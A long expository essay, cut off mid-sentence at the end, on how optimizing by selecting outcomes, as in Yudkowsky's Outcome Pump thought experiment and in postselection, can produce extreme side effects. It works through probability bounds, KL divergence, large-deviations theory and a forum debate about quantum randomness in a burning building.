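# Why optimizing by selecting outcomes produces extreme side effects, and when it does not

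## Selecting outcomes and choosing actions

Outcome selection means letting a random process run and keeping, or favouring, only the runs that end in a chosen result. It appears in statistics as selection bias, in biology as natural selection, and in physics and computer science as postselection. It requires no plan. Someone who reshuffles a deck until an ace lies on top doesn't need to know how to put one there. But the successful shuffles may also share other features, which come with the ace as side effects. These hardly matter with cards. In other settings, the harm from side effects can far outweigh the value of the result, and it is hard to tell in advance which settings those are.

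### The Outcome Pump

The best-known illustration is a thought experiment in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Someone in a wheelchair watches a building burn with their elderly mother inside. They have an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The pump has no mind and can't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and some pattern matching. The user holds up a photograph of their mother and defines the goal by her distance from the centre of the building, so that a reset becomes less likely the further away she gets.

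The user looks around for a fire engine or a strong runner, but the gas main explodes, and the blast throws the mother's body into the air and rapidly away from the former centre of the building. A falling beam kills the user before they can reach the Regret Button, the pump's built-in safeguard. Yudkowsky concludes that with such a device "no wish is safe" unless it includes the whole of the wisher's morality.

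In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky points out that the example is meant to show how much information it takes to specify what people value, and that it is not about an AI. The story also contains a second claim, about probabilities, that a device which only resets time would tend to reach its goal through an explosion. One can accept or reject this claim separately from the first.

### What resetting does to probabilities

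A few terms are enough to describe the pump and similar processes. In the examples, someone repeatedly rolls three fair dice until the total is high enough.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | The probabilities of the possible runs before any selection | 216 equally likely throws |
| Path | One complete way events can go, from the start to the result | First die 6, second die 5, third die 6 |
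| Target | The set of results that selection keeps | A total of 17 or more |
| Selection strength | One divided by the target's probability under the base distribution | Four throws in 216 reach 17, so the strength is 54 |
| Side effect | A change outside the target that selection makes more likely | The first die shows a six in three of the four kept throws, against one in six before |
| Best-of-N | Drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score | Throwing the three dice ten times and keeping the highest total |

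A side effect is extreme when the base process almost never produces it. For example, a gas main explosion would be extreme at most fires, but rolling a six on the first die is not.

Now give every path x a base probability P(x) and a reset probability r(x). On any one try, the pump produces x and lets it stand with probability P(x)(1 − r(x)). Write R for the overall chance that a try ends in a reset. Path x can become the final history on the first try, or on the second after one reset, or on the third after two, and so on, which gives

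P(x)(1 − r(x)) × (1 + R + R² + …) = P(x)(1 − r(x)) / (1 − R).

The divisor is the same for every path, so all that matters is the base probability times a weight of 1 − r. Yudkowsky's own example is a coin with a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails. Heads keeps a weight of 0.01 and tails a weight of 0.99, and the odds go from even to 99 to 1 for tails. (In the story nobody lives through the discarded tries, because a future containing a reset is inconsistent and never happens. The arithmetic comes out the same.)

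With a hard target, the pump keeps runs that land inside the target (weight 1) and resets the rest (weight 0). The formula then reduces to the conditional probability of a path given that the target occurs. The probability of every path inside the target rises by the same factor, which is the selection strength. Each of the four high throws of the dice goes from 1 in 216 to 1 in 4, a factor of 54, which is also the average number of throws needed to get one of them. Because the factor is the same for every successful path, if one successful path was a hundred times as likely as another before selection, it is still a hundred times as likely afterwards.

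A graded target has weights that rise with a score, so selection changes the odds among successful paths. Yudkowsky describes a machine that spits out money, with a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The weights are one in a hundred million and one in ten million, so selection multiplies the odds of $100 relative to $10 by ten. Yudkowsky says that a user can get a result that tends to be as high as possible this way, but that depends on the machine's base probabilities. If the machine pays out $10 a thousand times as often as $100 before selection, the odds after selection still favour $10 by a hundred to one. A graded target favours extreme outcomes only if its weights rise faster than the base probabilities fall. The mother's distance from the building is also a graded target, but the story gives no figures for it.

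Best-of-N doesn't set a threshold in advance, but the best of N draws is on average in about the top 1/N of the base distribution, so the strength of selection is roughly N.

### Postselection in computing and physics

The Outcome Pump is hypothetical, but computer scientists routinely study its rule. *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (Scott Aaronson, 2004) defines postselection as the power to discard every run of a computation in which a given event does not occur. Aaronson's example is a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. A computer with this power can find values that make the formula true by setting the variables at random and discarding every run in which the formula comes out false. With fifty variables and a single solution, the selection strength is 2 to the 50th power, about a million billion, and the result is just the solution.

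Aaronson also explains why the output of one postselected computation cannot safely be used as input to another. The second computation discards some runs and may keep the ones in which the first made an error, so it can magnify the first's error rate without limit, however small that rate is.

A laboratory experiment shows the same thing on a small scale. *Closed timelike curves via post-selection* (Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues, 2010) models a time machine as a postselected process and uses it to stage the grandfather paradox with single photons. A photon stands for the time traveller's past self, and a "quantum gun", a plate that rotates the photon's polarization, can flip its state. The experimenters could set the gun anywhere from a sure miss to a sure hit, and two probes recorded the polarization before and after the shot. They kept only the runs in which the photon ended in the same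 entangled state in which it began, the condition that stands for successful time travel. In those runs the probes practically never disagreed (the probability was 0.01 ± 0.04), so the gun had practically always misfired. A more accurate gun left fewer runs to keep, but kills remained practically absent from them. No photon went back in time, and the experimenters got this result simply by discarding the other runs.

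In *Time Travel and Computing*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) had expected similar failures from time machines in general. If only consistent histories can happen, some odd coincidence or accident will thwart every attempt to prevent one's own birth, perhaps by disabling the time machine. Yudkowsky's pump likewise suffers a mechanical failure before it reaches a target that is too unlikely. Moravec also describes a tamer use, a time loop around a box that checks routes for a travelling salesman. The box passes on a route unchanged if it is shorter than a set limit and replaces any longer one with the next on its list, so the loop settles at once on a short route.

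Selection does not create a new kind of event in any of these cases; the misfire, for example, was already possible. Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues (2010) state in *The quantum mechanics of time travel through post-selected teleportation* that anything that happens in their model could also happen, with some probability, in conventional quantum mechanics. Postselection rescales the probabilities and can make small ones large.

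### The distribution before selection

Everything so far takes the base distribution as given. Optimization strength and side effects both depend on this distribution, which is much harder to write down for a burning building than for dice.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how strongly a process optimizes by how probable a result at least as good would be without optimization. The base-2 logarithm of one over that probability gives the measure in bits. Selection strength is one over that probability, without the logarithm, when the target is everything at least as good as the actual outcome, so a strength of 1,000 is about ten bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of possible outcomes with a default distribution, which is what one expects after doing nothing or taking some default action. Getting the second-best of eight equally likely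 outcomes counts as two bits. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that finding the default distribution is basically the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the measure means little until somebody has settled what counts as normal in each place.

Side effects need the same reference point. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), researchers who try to stop artificial agents from causing side effects typically define a baseline, often what would happen if the agent did nothing, and penalize departures from it. For a selector, the natural baseline is the process without selection. If the gas main would have exploded anyway, the explosion is not a side effect of the pump, even though it killed the user's mother.

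The story is surprising partly because people are poor at imagining this distribution. A person asked to get someone out of a fire thinks of things a rescuer would do, not of blowing up the building, so the request sounds safe. Yudkowsky compares this to the mistake of early biologists who thought that selection for small populations would produce animals that restrained their own breeding. When experimenters enforced such selection in the laboratory, it produced cannibalism. The biologists had considered only solutions they would have used themselves, and cannibalism was not among them.

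### Choosing an action for its effects

An agent that chooses actions starts from the actions available to it, rather than from an outcome. It uses its beliefs about what each action would lead to, and how it values those results, to pick the best action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how artificial systems could cause a catastrophe, defines the comparison using two cases that start from the same history. The agent takes action a in one case and action b in the other, then follows the same rule for everything afterwards. Action a is better than b if its expected value is higher.

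An example with invented figures shows how choosing an action differs from selecting an outcome. Suppose that in half of all runs the person outside the burning building telephones the fire brigade. The mother gets out alive in 40 of every 100 runs with a call and 10 of every 100 without one. An agent that compares the two actions makes the call and has a 40% chance of saving her. An Outcome Pump with a live rescue as its hard target saves her every time. Its selection strength is only 4, since a quarter of all runs end in a live rescue. In a fifth of the runs it keeps, nobody telephoned, and she got out because a neighbour happened to pass or because she found the stairs. In the rest, somebody did telephone, but the call alone would have worked only 40% of the time, so the pump has also selected for other conditions that helped, such as light traffic and a fire crew that was ready to leave.

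The agent changes only its action and whatever follows from it, so traffic and neighbours stay as likely to help as they were. The pump shifts everything that helps decide the result, including luck, which here means every factor other than the chooser's action. Causal decision theory formalises this separation between action and luck by treating an action as set from outside. Because the pump shifts luck too, what successful runs have in common is a bad guide to what to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that even if successful runs pass through some state more often, choosing to reach that state may not help, because other features may explain the association. For example, runs that end in rescue may have more rain and therefore more open umbrellas, but opening an umbrella does not help put out the fire.

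An agent that values only the mother's distance from the building may still cause a gas explosion on purpose, but it has to be able to reach the gas main. An agent whose only tool is a telephone can do no harm beyond what its calls lead to, while the pump can select any accident that has a chance of happening.

### Selection and control

An older distinction sounds similar but divides cases differently. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) complains that people use "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process can produce any candidate from some space of possibilities, get feedback on how good it is, and try another; only the final output matters. Demski's simplest example is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, which is a much weaker optimizer than natural selection because it makes a single pass, while natural selection repeats.

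A control process follows only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, reads its sensors and adjusts its course, and each adjustment changes what it can do afterwards. Like a selection process, it hits a small target, but the target is small only compared with the flights the missile could have taken and didn't. A thermostat is a simpler example of a control process.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller, since every move in the real game counts, but it selects its moves by searching through many imagined ones. Demski likens the difference to that between a map and the territory. The search ranks moves using the program's model of the game, but how good they are depends on the real game. Demski admits to having no formal definition of the distinction, and all the candidates considered in the essay have problems. For instance, selection can't be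 defined by perfect feedback, because the usual method of training neural networks is a search with imperfect feedback.

Demski distinguishes between trying many options and having only one attempt. The contrast between the pump and the person with the telephone depends instead on what the options are. A planner that searches over imagined actions is selecting in Demski's sense, but it selects among actions and judges each one by the whole range of results that might follow, including unlucky ones. The pump selects among complete histories, in which the results of chance events are already fixed. A planner also selects an outcome if it imagines a thousand complete futures, picks the one that ends best and copies the actions it took there. The lucky events in that future may not happen in the real one. The contrast doesn't apply to a thermostat, which compares neither actions nor histories.

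The explosion is therefore not due to search as such, and it may not be due to selecting outcomes either. Selecting outcomes solves Aaronson's formula and finds Moravec's salesman a short route, under far stronger selection than most rescues would need. But the formula's only possible outcomes are settings of its fifty variables, whereas a burning building contains windows, beams and a gas main. Readers dispute whether the gas main would explode even there, and the story leaves out how steeply the pump favours distance. It is thus unclear whether a selector takes strange paths because it selects, or because of what it selects from and how strongly.

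## Estimating how far selection can multiply a harm

Two probabilities put a ceiling on the damage that selection can do: how often the harm happens before selection, and how often the target does. Call the harm H and the target T. Selection on a hard target keeps only the runs inside T, so the harm then has probability

P(H given T) = P(H and T) / P(T).

H and T can't happen together more often than H happens at all, and therefore

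P(H given T) ≤ P(H) / P(T).

Selection can multiply the probability of a harm by at most the selection strength. If a harm has a base probability of one in a million, selection can raise that probability above one in a thousand only if the target's base probability is below one in a thousand.

In the example with three dice and a target of 17 or more, selection raises the probability of three sixes by the full factor of 54, from 1 in 216 to 1 in 4. Three ones are just as rare and have the same ceiling of 1 in 4, but selection removes them because they miss the target. The exact multiplier is P(T given H) / P(T), the rate at which harmful runs reach the target divided by the rate for all runs. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every harmful run reaches the target. If the harm is more common than the target, the ceiling on its probability is above 1, so the bound is useless.

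H can be the set of all runs in which a bystander dies, from whatever cause. The bound then requires knowing only how often bystanders die at fires in general. It doesn't require foreseeing every path to a goal, which Yudkowsky argues nobody can do when patching a wish. If records show no bystander deaths at 10,000 comparable fires, the probability of one is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and selecting for a target that occurs in a third of all runs could raise this to 9 in 10,000 at most. But showing in the same way that a harm is rarer than one in a million would take records of three million fires without it.

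### Graded targets

A graded target gives each path x a weight w(x), which for the pump is one minus the reset probability. After selection, the probability of the harm is the share of the total weight that falls on harmful runs. No harmful run has more than the largest weight, so

P(H after selection) ≤ P(H) × (largest weight / average weight),

where the average is over the base distribution. For a hard target, the largest weight is 1 and the average is P(T), which gives the first bound again.

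Only the ratio of the weights matters, not how often the pump resets overall. In Yudkowsky's money example, the pump resets at least 99.99999% of the tries, but the weights of the two payouts differ only by a factor of ten, so selection can't make either payout more than ten times as likely. Nearly all the resets affect both payouts equally, so they don't favor either one. Similarly, a pump whose reset probability never exceeds 99% can't make any harm more than a hundred times as likely, because all its weights lie between 0.01 and 1.

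### The cost of conditioning

The bound limits each event separately. A different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, describes how far selection moves the distribution as a whole. For a distribution Q and a base distribution P, it is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P(x)).

That is, we take the logarithm of the factor by which each path's probability has changed, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

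Conditioning on T multiplies the probability of every kept path by 1/P(T). The logarithm of this factor is the same for every kept path, so its average is exactly ln(1/P(T)). For the dice, this is ln 54, or about 4.0. This average is the same quantity as Yudkowsky's optimization power, but with a natural logarithm instead of base 2.

No other distribution that always hits the target is closer to the base. To see this, write P_T for the base distribution conditioned on T, and let Q be any distribution confined to T. Inside T, P(x) equals P(T) × P_T(x). Substituting this into the definition gives

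D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_T) + ln(1/P(T)).

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only if Q is P_T. The left side is ln 216, about 5.4, for a trickster who reaches 17 by always placing three sixes on the table, compared with 4.0 for the pump.

Of all devices that guarantee the target, the pump therefore has the smallest divergence from the base distribution. This is a weak kind of safety, because the divergence is an average and can stay small even when a rare event becomes far more likely. Conditioning on a target with probability 0.35 produces a divergence of ln(1/0.35), or about 1.05, and can't multiply the probability of any harm by more than about 2.9. A process that isn't confined to the target could produce the same divergence by raising a one-in-a-million harm to almost 10% and leaving everything else in proportion.

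### The burning building

The figures below compare two targets that someone might set for the mother in the burning building. They are illustrative and separate from those in the telephone example.

| | Outside within 20 minutes | 100 metres away within 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue or escape, before selection | 0.35 | 10⁻¹² |
| Explosion that meets the target, before selection | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
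| Selection strength | About 2.9 | About 10 million |
| Explosion, after selection | About 3 in a million | About 99,999 in 100,000 |

An explosion that meets the five-second target is ten times rarer than one that meets the twenty-minute target, yet selection makes it nearly certain. No one can carry a person 100 metres in five seconds, so almost nothing else meets the target. Before selection, the explosion was already 100,000 times more likely than a rescue within five seconds, and selection only removed the runs in which neither happened.

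The KL divergence does not help here. For the five-second target, the pump's distribution is almost all explosions, and its divergence from the base is about 16. A distribution confined to five-second rescues would have a divergence of about 28, so the only good way to meet this target is also much further from the base.

The twenty-minute target doesn't make an explosion likely, but it can make ordinary harms more common. If the mother jumps and breaks a leg in 5% of runs without selection, selection can raise that to 14%. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the user tries to fix the wish by forbidding outcomes that scatter the building materials, and the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Such falls aren't rare at fires, so even weak selection could produce one.

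Patches also affect the two targets differently. Forbidding explosions removes three in a million of the kept runs for the twenty-minute target and changes almost nothing else. For the five-second target, it removes nearly all of them, so the pump has to select much harder among the remaining runs. Suppose an accident nobody has thought of also meets the five-second target, with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁰. It accounts for one in a thousand kept runs before the patch and 99 in a hundred after it.

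The Regret Button is a patch of this kind, since the pump resets almost every run in which the user presses it. Suppose the user would press it after 999 explosions in 1,000. The button then makes explosions count a thousandth as much, but with the five-second target they are still a hundred times as likely as rescue. In practically all the explosions that the pump keeps, the user hasn't pressed the button, perhaps because a beam fell first. If a beam disables the user after one explosion in 2,000, those cases make up about half of the explosions kept.

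Neither column describes the pump in the story, whose target is graded by distance and has no cut-off. The result depends on how steeply the weight rises with distance. Suppose a rescue leaves her 30 metres away and an explosion throws her 100 metres, with the base probabilities of the twenty-minute column. The explosion is more likely than the rescue only if its weight is more than 350,000 times as large. If weight is proportional to distance, it is about three times as large, and there is one explosion for every 100,000 rescues. If weight grows tenfold with every ten metres, it is ten million times as large, and explosions outnumber rescues by almost 30 to 1. The two payouts in Yudkowsky's money example have weights proportional to the money, and a pump that weighted distance in the same way would almost never blow up the building. Reliably getting the highest possible result would take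 a much steeper function. Yudkowsky also doesn't specify when the pump measures the distance, and as the table shows, the time allowed can matter as much as the distance.

### Which probabilities the pump samples

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argues that the essay is wrong and that only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe. People get out of burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and hurl them out, so the pump will cause an explosion only if its function strongly favours explosions. Kwa thinks the essay is wrong because it was written before quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution.

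Kwa proposes two settings. In one, the pump resets with probability 99.9999% unless the mother is more than 100 metres away after five seconds, which Kwa says might cause something weird like an explosion. With the figures above, though, the mother is still close by and the building hasn't exploded in ten cases out of eleven, because each failed run keeps a millionth of its weight and together the failed runs outweigh the explosions ten to one. The other setting allows twenty minutes and resets failures with probability 99.9%. If success again has a base probability of 0.35, the pump succeeds 99.8% of the time, almost always by an ordinary rescue.

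Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, partly agrees. Ngo points out that a device that only reruns events until they meet a condition can't be trying to subvert the wish, so it may not be as bad as a malicious genie. That depends on the details of the function, and Ngo suspects that some fairly simple function would make the pump reasonably safe.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defends the essay, objecting mainly that Kwa uses the wrong probabilities. In a classical, deterministic universe, resetting to the same state would lead to the same future every time, and the pump could never work. The pump must therefore rely on quantum randomness, and it samples from the futures that physics allows from that exact state, which may be nothing like what a person expects. Habryka guesses that the result would be close to moving particles the smallest distance that achieves the goal. That might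 favour a chain reaction started by a little local heating, but it would not favour a fire engine arriving five minutes early.

The objection is mathematically sound. Someone who says that rescue has a 35% chance may mean that events could still go either way from the exact state of the world at that moment, or that events are almost settled and they don't know which way. The pump can resample only what is not yet settled, so it can change little in the second case.

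Suppose that a rescue is practically certain in 35% of the possible starting states, and that in the other 65% the mother will almost certainly stay inside, with a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of rescue and a 10⁻¹² chance of an explosion. To someone who doesn't know the starting state, the probability of rescue is 0.35 and the probability of an explosion is below 10⁻¹². Selection raises the overall chance of an explosion to about 65%, far more than the threefold increase that the bound seems to allow, because the pump can't change the starting state. In the 65% of cases where that state is bad, the pump can only select among the rare outcomes that get the mother out, and an explosion is a thousand times as likely as a rescue.

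The bound still holds for each starting state separately. It fails only if someone applies it to probabilities that mix what the process redraws with facts that stay fixed but are unknown. Most ordinary selectors don't have this problem. For example, someone who reshuffles a deck redraws the whole order of the cards each time, so past frequencies are the right probabilities to use.

Kwa replies that the pump in the argument was always meant to sample from the quantum distribution, and that the conclusion holds unless the building was bound to kill the mother or already contained something likely to explode. But Kwa concedes that events might be very deterministic over five minutes. Habryka says he doesn't trust his own reasoning about such astronomically small probabilities.

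### Chance over seconds and minutes

How much remains undetermined depends on how fast quantum uncertainty grows, and among molecules it grows almost immediately. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) models various materials as colliding spheres and counts the collisions before quantum uncertainty mainly determines which spheres collide next. It takes 25 collisions for bumper cars and eight for billiard balls, but less than one for air or water. In air, the uncertainty in how two colliding molecules line up is about 3 nanometres, roughly eighteen times a molecule's radius.

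Large things take longer to become uncertain. According to *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023), the gravitational effect of a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy makes an air molecule's direction on Earth completely uncertain after about 30 collisions, but a large-scale weather pattern becomes uncertain only after a couple of weeks. The outcome of a rescue from a fire becomes uncertain somewhere between those two times.

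The closest estimate for that range comes from Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*. They simulated a simplified model of turbulence in which the only noise was the thermal jostling of molecules. The noise disturbed the smallest eddies, which disturbed slightly larger ones, and so on upwards. Above about 10 centimetres, eddies of size ℓ became random after a time of

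t = 3.4 × ε^(−1/3) × ℓ^(2/3),

where ε is the rate at which the turbulence dissipates energy per unit of mass. With their value for air near the ground, this gives about 10 seconds for eddies of one metre, 46 seconds for ten metres and 17 minutes for a kilometre. In five seconds, only eddies smaller than about 35 centimetres become random. Fire stirs the air much harder than wind does. If the formula also holds for hot smoke, a thousand times the dissipation would make all these times ten times shorter.

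Thermal noise helps the pump only if it comes from quantum events, because in a classical world each reset would repeat the same jostling. Albrecht and Phillips argue that the randomness of molecules in air and water is entirely quantum.

The fluid mechanics is less certain. According to *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025), nobody had tested the effect in the full three-dimensional equations of fluid flow, even numerically. *Beyond chaos* (2025) adds that the noise has to exceed some minimum level, and it is not obvious that thermal noise does. But Bandak and colleagues estimate that this minimum shrinks so fast in strongly turbulent flows that thermal noise easily exceeds it.

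Kwa and Habryka posted their disagreement on LessWrong in January 2024 as two questions. *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* (Kwa, 2024), the first, describes a one-metre cube holding one mole of argon, about 6 × 10²³ atoms, in which one atom moves by a ten-billionth of a metre in a random direction. The question is whether an observer who knows everything else about the gas could predict, with more than 51% confidence, which half of the box will hold more atoms after 20 seconds. Kwa thought not, because colliding spheres are a standard example of chaos. Habryka thought the observer could be right more than 99.999% of the time, because with so many atoms some structure should stay predictable.

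One reply to *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* estimates that the error would reach its maximum in about a tenth of a second, based on published growth rates for such systems. In other replies, commenters look for structure that might survive, and the best candidate is standing sound waves. One commenter thinks it plausible that the box has a wave at 300 hertz with a quality factor (a measure of how slowly a vibration dies away) in the thousands. At a factor of 3,000, about 0.2% of the wave's amplitude would remain after 20 seconds, and at 9,000 about 12%. Nobody in the discussion knew the true quality factor. In any case, the question is about a tiny surplus of atoms in a sealed box at rest, and small disturbances can grow in far more ways in a fire.

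Random eddies could change where the smoke goes and whether a staircase stays passable, but they aren't enough to make a rescue random, because a fire engine won't arrive unless somebody has called it. The pump might have to act through people's brains, and whether it could is also disputed. Ngo thinks the brains of the firefighters or the mother would be easier to influence than a gas main, since small changes in a brain can have large effects. Habryka thinks brains are too redundant for that.

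*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes how a single photon could affect what a brain does. The photon is absorbed near a sodium channel in a neuron, the channel opens, the neuron fires and others follow. Albrecht and Phillips cite an uncertainty of about a millisecond in the timing of nerve signals, which others have attributed to random motion in the ion channels, and calculate that this is enough to change a coin toss by half a turn. They call this a plausibility argument. It suggests that chance can change the timing of an action, or perhaps tip a nearly balanced decision, but it doesn't show that chance could easily make a firefighter set out for a fire that nobody has reported.

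The second question covered a much longer period. In *Will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election?* (2024), Kwa asked whether quantum randomness leaves more than 0.1% uncertainty in the result of an American presidential election about four years ahead, even for an observer who knows everything else. Kwa argued that it does, because the weather amplifies small disturbances and elections depend on illnesses, gaffes and assassinations. Habryka disagreed, arguing that the observer could find many more patterns that last than people can.

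Most of the answers sided with Kwa. A user called faul_sname calculated that two inches of rain in one Florida county on election day in 2000 would have moved the margin by 634 votes towards Al Gore, who lost the state by 537. Of 140 early November days in the local weather records, one had that much rain. Steven Byrnes estimated a chance of at least 10% that the election is close enough for random events to decide it, and a chance of at least 1% that new quantum randomness would then flip it. Multiplying these gives at least 0.1%. Byrnes's own guess was between 1% and 10%.

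If Byrnes is right, the election is still mostly settled four years ahead. This supports Habryka less than it might seem to, because a pump doesn't need much uncertainty. If the exact state of the world leaves a 0.1% chance of rescue, the selection strength is 1,000, so the probability of a one-in-a-million explosion can't rise above one in a thousand. Near-determinism becomes dangerous only if it makes rescue about as rare as the explosion, or rarer.

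The estimates for turbulence make it likely that much about a fire is still undetermined over twenty minutes. If so, Kwa's conclusion is probably right for a mother who has some way out or a rescuer on the way. Over five seconds very little is undetermined, and Kwa and Habryka both expect strange results. Habryka has shown that the relevant probabilities are not a person's expectations, which is an important correction, but has not shown that physics makes explosions more likely. Ngo adds that if the pump does sample from a bizarre distribution, the machine is at fault, not the wish. Habryka answers that physics itself is a bizarre distribution. This disagreement matters little to someone who has to predict the result, because they need the probabilities of the process that actually runs.

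### Malfunction as the limit

So far the pump has worked perfectly. Suppose instead that its sensors wrongly report success in one failed run in a billion. The pump keeps these runs along with the true successes, and if m is the error rate, the share of kept runs that really reach the target is about

P(T) / (P(T) + m).

On the five-second target, where P(T) is about 10⁻⁷, 99% of the kept runs are genuine. If the user forbids explosions, leaving only the rescues with probability 10⁻¹², the share drops to 0.1%. In the other 99.9%, the mother is still near the building but the scanner has wrongly recorded her as 100 metres away. The genuine share falls further as the wish becomes more demanding. Aaronson's warning about feeding one postselected computation into another has the same basis.

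These errors can have side effects of their own. If thick smoke makes a false reading a thousand times as likely, most of the runs the pump keeps by mistake will have thick smoke, which is dangerous for anyone still inside.

If the pump breaks down and stops resetting, the current run becomes final. If each try has a breakdown probability of b, the pump breaks before reaching the target with probability of about b / (P(T) + b). If the breakdown is unrelated to the fire, the user gets an ordinary run rather than a selected one. When the target is as rare as a five-second rescue, the mother has not moved in almost all such runs.

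Unreliable sensors also limit how far selection can multiply a harm. A pump that keeps at least one failed run in a billion can't multiply any harm by more than about a billion, however rare its target. This makes the explosion less likely even in a nearly deterministic world. In the bad starting states described earlier, a rescue had a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and an explosion 10⁻¹². With an error rate of one in a billion, the pump would keep a thousand false readings for every explosion, and the mother would usually stay where she was. Ngo suggested that corrupted sensors were a more likely result than an explosion. For the story to end as Yudkowsky tells it, the explosion has to score well enough to beat every ordinary rescue and be more likely than a fault in the pump.

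## Finding the path by which a rare target is reached

Predicting what a selector will produce requires comparing the different ways of reaching the target. The ways that were most likely before selection make up most of the kept runs, even if all of them were very unlikely. Frank den Hollander states this principle in the textbook *Large Deviations*, writing that a large deviation happens "in the least unlikely of all the unlikely ways". Large deviations theory is the branch of probability that estimates how quickly rare events become rarer as a system grows and describes how they come about.

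### Many small shifts

Suppose someone throws a thousand fair dice and keeps the throw only if the dice average at least 4. The expected average is 3.5, and a throw is kept about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The table shows how often a single die lands on each face, first in all throws and then in the kept throws.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
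| After selection | 10.3% | 12.3% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 24.7% |

Although the selection strength is about 10²⁰, every die becomes only slightly more likely to land on a high number, and no face of any die becomes even 1.5 times as likely.

Each face in the bottom row is about 1.19 times as likely as the face below it. Mathematicians call this pattern exponential tilting. If p(x) is the probability of the value x before selection, the tilted probability is

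q(x) = p(x) e^(λx) / Σ p(y) e^(λy),

where λ is whatever number gives the required average (about 0.175 for the dice). A set of lecture notes, Tel Aviv University's *The least unlikely way maximizes entropy* (2015), has an example with rounder figures. A quantity takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the target is an average of at least 3/7. The tilted probabilities are then 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, so each step up doubles the probability.

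The Gibbs conditioning principle is the theorem that selection on an average leads to the tilted distribution. In its standard form it has four conditions:

- The parts (here, the dice) are independent and have the same distribution.
- The target restricts only the average of the parts, or more generally how often each value occurs. If two sets of frequencies qualify, any mixture of them has to qualify too.
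- Some value of λ gives the required average. This fails if extreme values are too common, because the sum in the formula is then infinite.
- There are many parts. The theorem describes a limit, and it is about any few of the parts within a growing total.

Yu (2022) proves the principle in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* using the KL divergence. Because the n parts were independent before selection, their divergences add up to at most the total divergence caused by conditioning, ln(1/P(T)), and each is at most ln(1/P(T))/n. A part with the required average must also diverge by at least as much as the tilted distribution, which is the closest distribution to the base with that average. For the thousand dice, these upper and lower bounds are 0.046 and 0.043. The bounds converge as n grows, so each part's distribution converges to the tilted distribution.

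The same calculation shows how much less likely other ways of averaging 4 are. For example, a third of the dice could show a six while the other faces stayed equally common. That pattern is about 50 times rarer than the tilted one with a hundred dice, and about 10¹⁷ times rarer with a thousand. Every particular sequence of a thousand faces is equally likely, including a thousand sixes, so the tilted pattern is more likely only because far more sequences fit it.

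Coin tosses work the same way. In Nautilus' *How to Build a Probability Microscope*, the statistician David Steinsaltz imagines a trader who starts with a million dollars and makes a million trades, each equally likely to raise or lower the trader's fortune by half a percent. A gain and a loss together leave the trader with slightly less than before, so a typical trader ends with about $3.73, and fewer than one in a hundred break even. But breaking even takes winning only 50.125% of the trades, so someone who studied the successful traders one trade at a time would find almost nothing unusual.

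*Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (Cator and Ferrari, 2025) proves a version of the principle for parts with different distributions, provided that their total variability keeps growing as parts are added. Each distribution must be log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its probability curve bends downwards, as it does for the normal distribution. With normal distributions, each part's average shifts in proportion to its variance, so the parts that already varied most shift the most.

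In an example from Steinsaltz's Nautilus article, ordinary callers and video gamers each use 10,000 lines of a telephone network on average, but each gamer uses five lines at once, which makes the gamers' total demand more variable. If the network has 21,000 lines, then when it overloads, the gamers are using about 8% more than their average and the callers only about 2% more. Someone could calculate this before ever seeing an overload.

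The most likely path also depends on how the target is defined. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a quantity that random noise pushes around while a pull draws it back to zero. If we keep only long runs in which the quantity's average is 4, they look like runs of the same process with the pull directed at 4 instead of zero. If we instead keep runs in which the average of its square is 4, when the usual value is a half, they look like runs in which the pull still points to zero but is an eighth as strong, so the quantity swings widely in both directions.

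When a target depends on how the parts relate to each other, a side effect can be absent under a moderate target and appear suddenly under a slightly stricter one. *Gibbs conditioning, atypical consensus and splitting Gibbs measures on random regular graphs* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a large random network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours and each person independently holds one of two opinions. If neighbours happen to agree unusually often, the likeliest explanation is that their opinions have become correlated, rather than that individuals lean towards one opinion. When everyone has three neighbours and both opinions are equally common to begin with, the two camps stay balanced as long as the target is no more than 75% of neighbouring pairs in agreement. Above that, one opinion takes a majority across the whole network.

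### One large event

In all these cases, selection spreads the change over many parts, but with other distributions it concentrates the change in one part. Two small examples show the difference.

Take two independent standard normal variables, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep only the cases where they sum to 8. If the first is x, the second is 8 − x, and the joint density depends on

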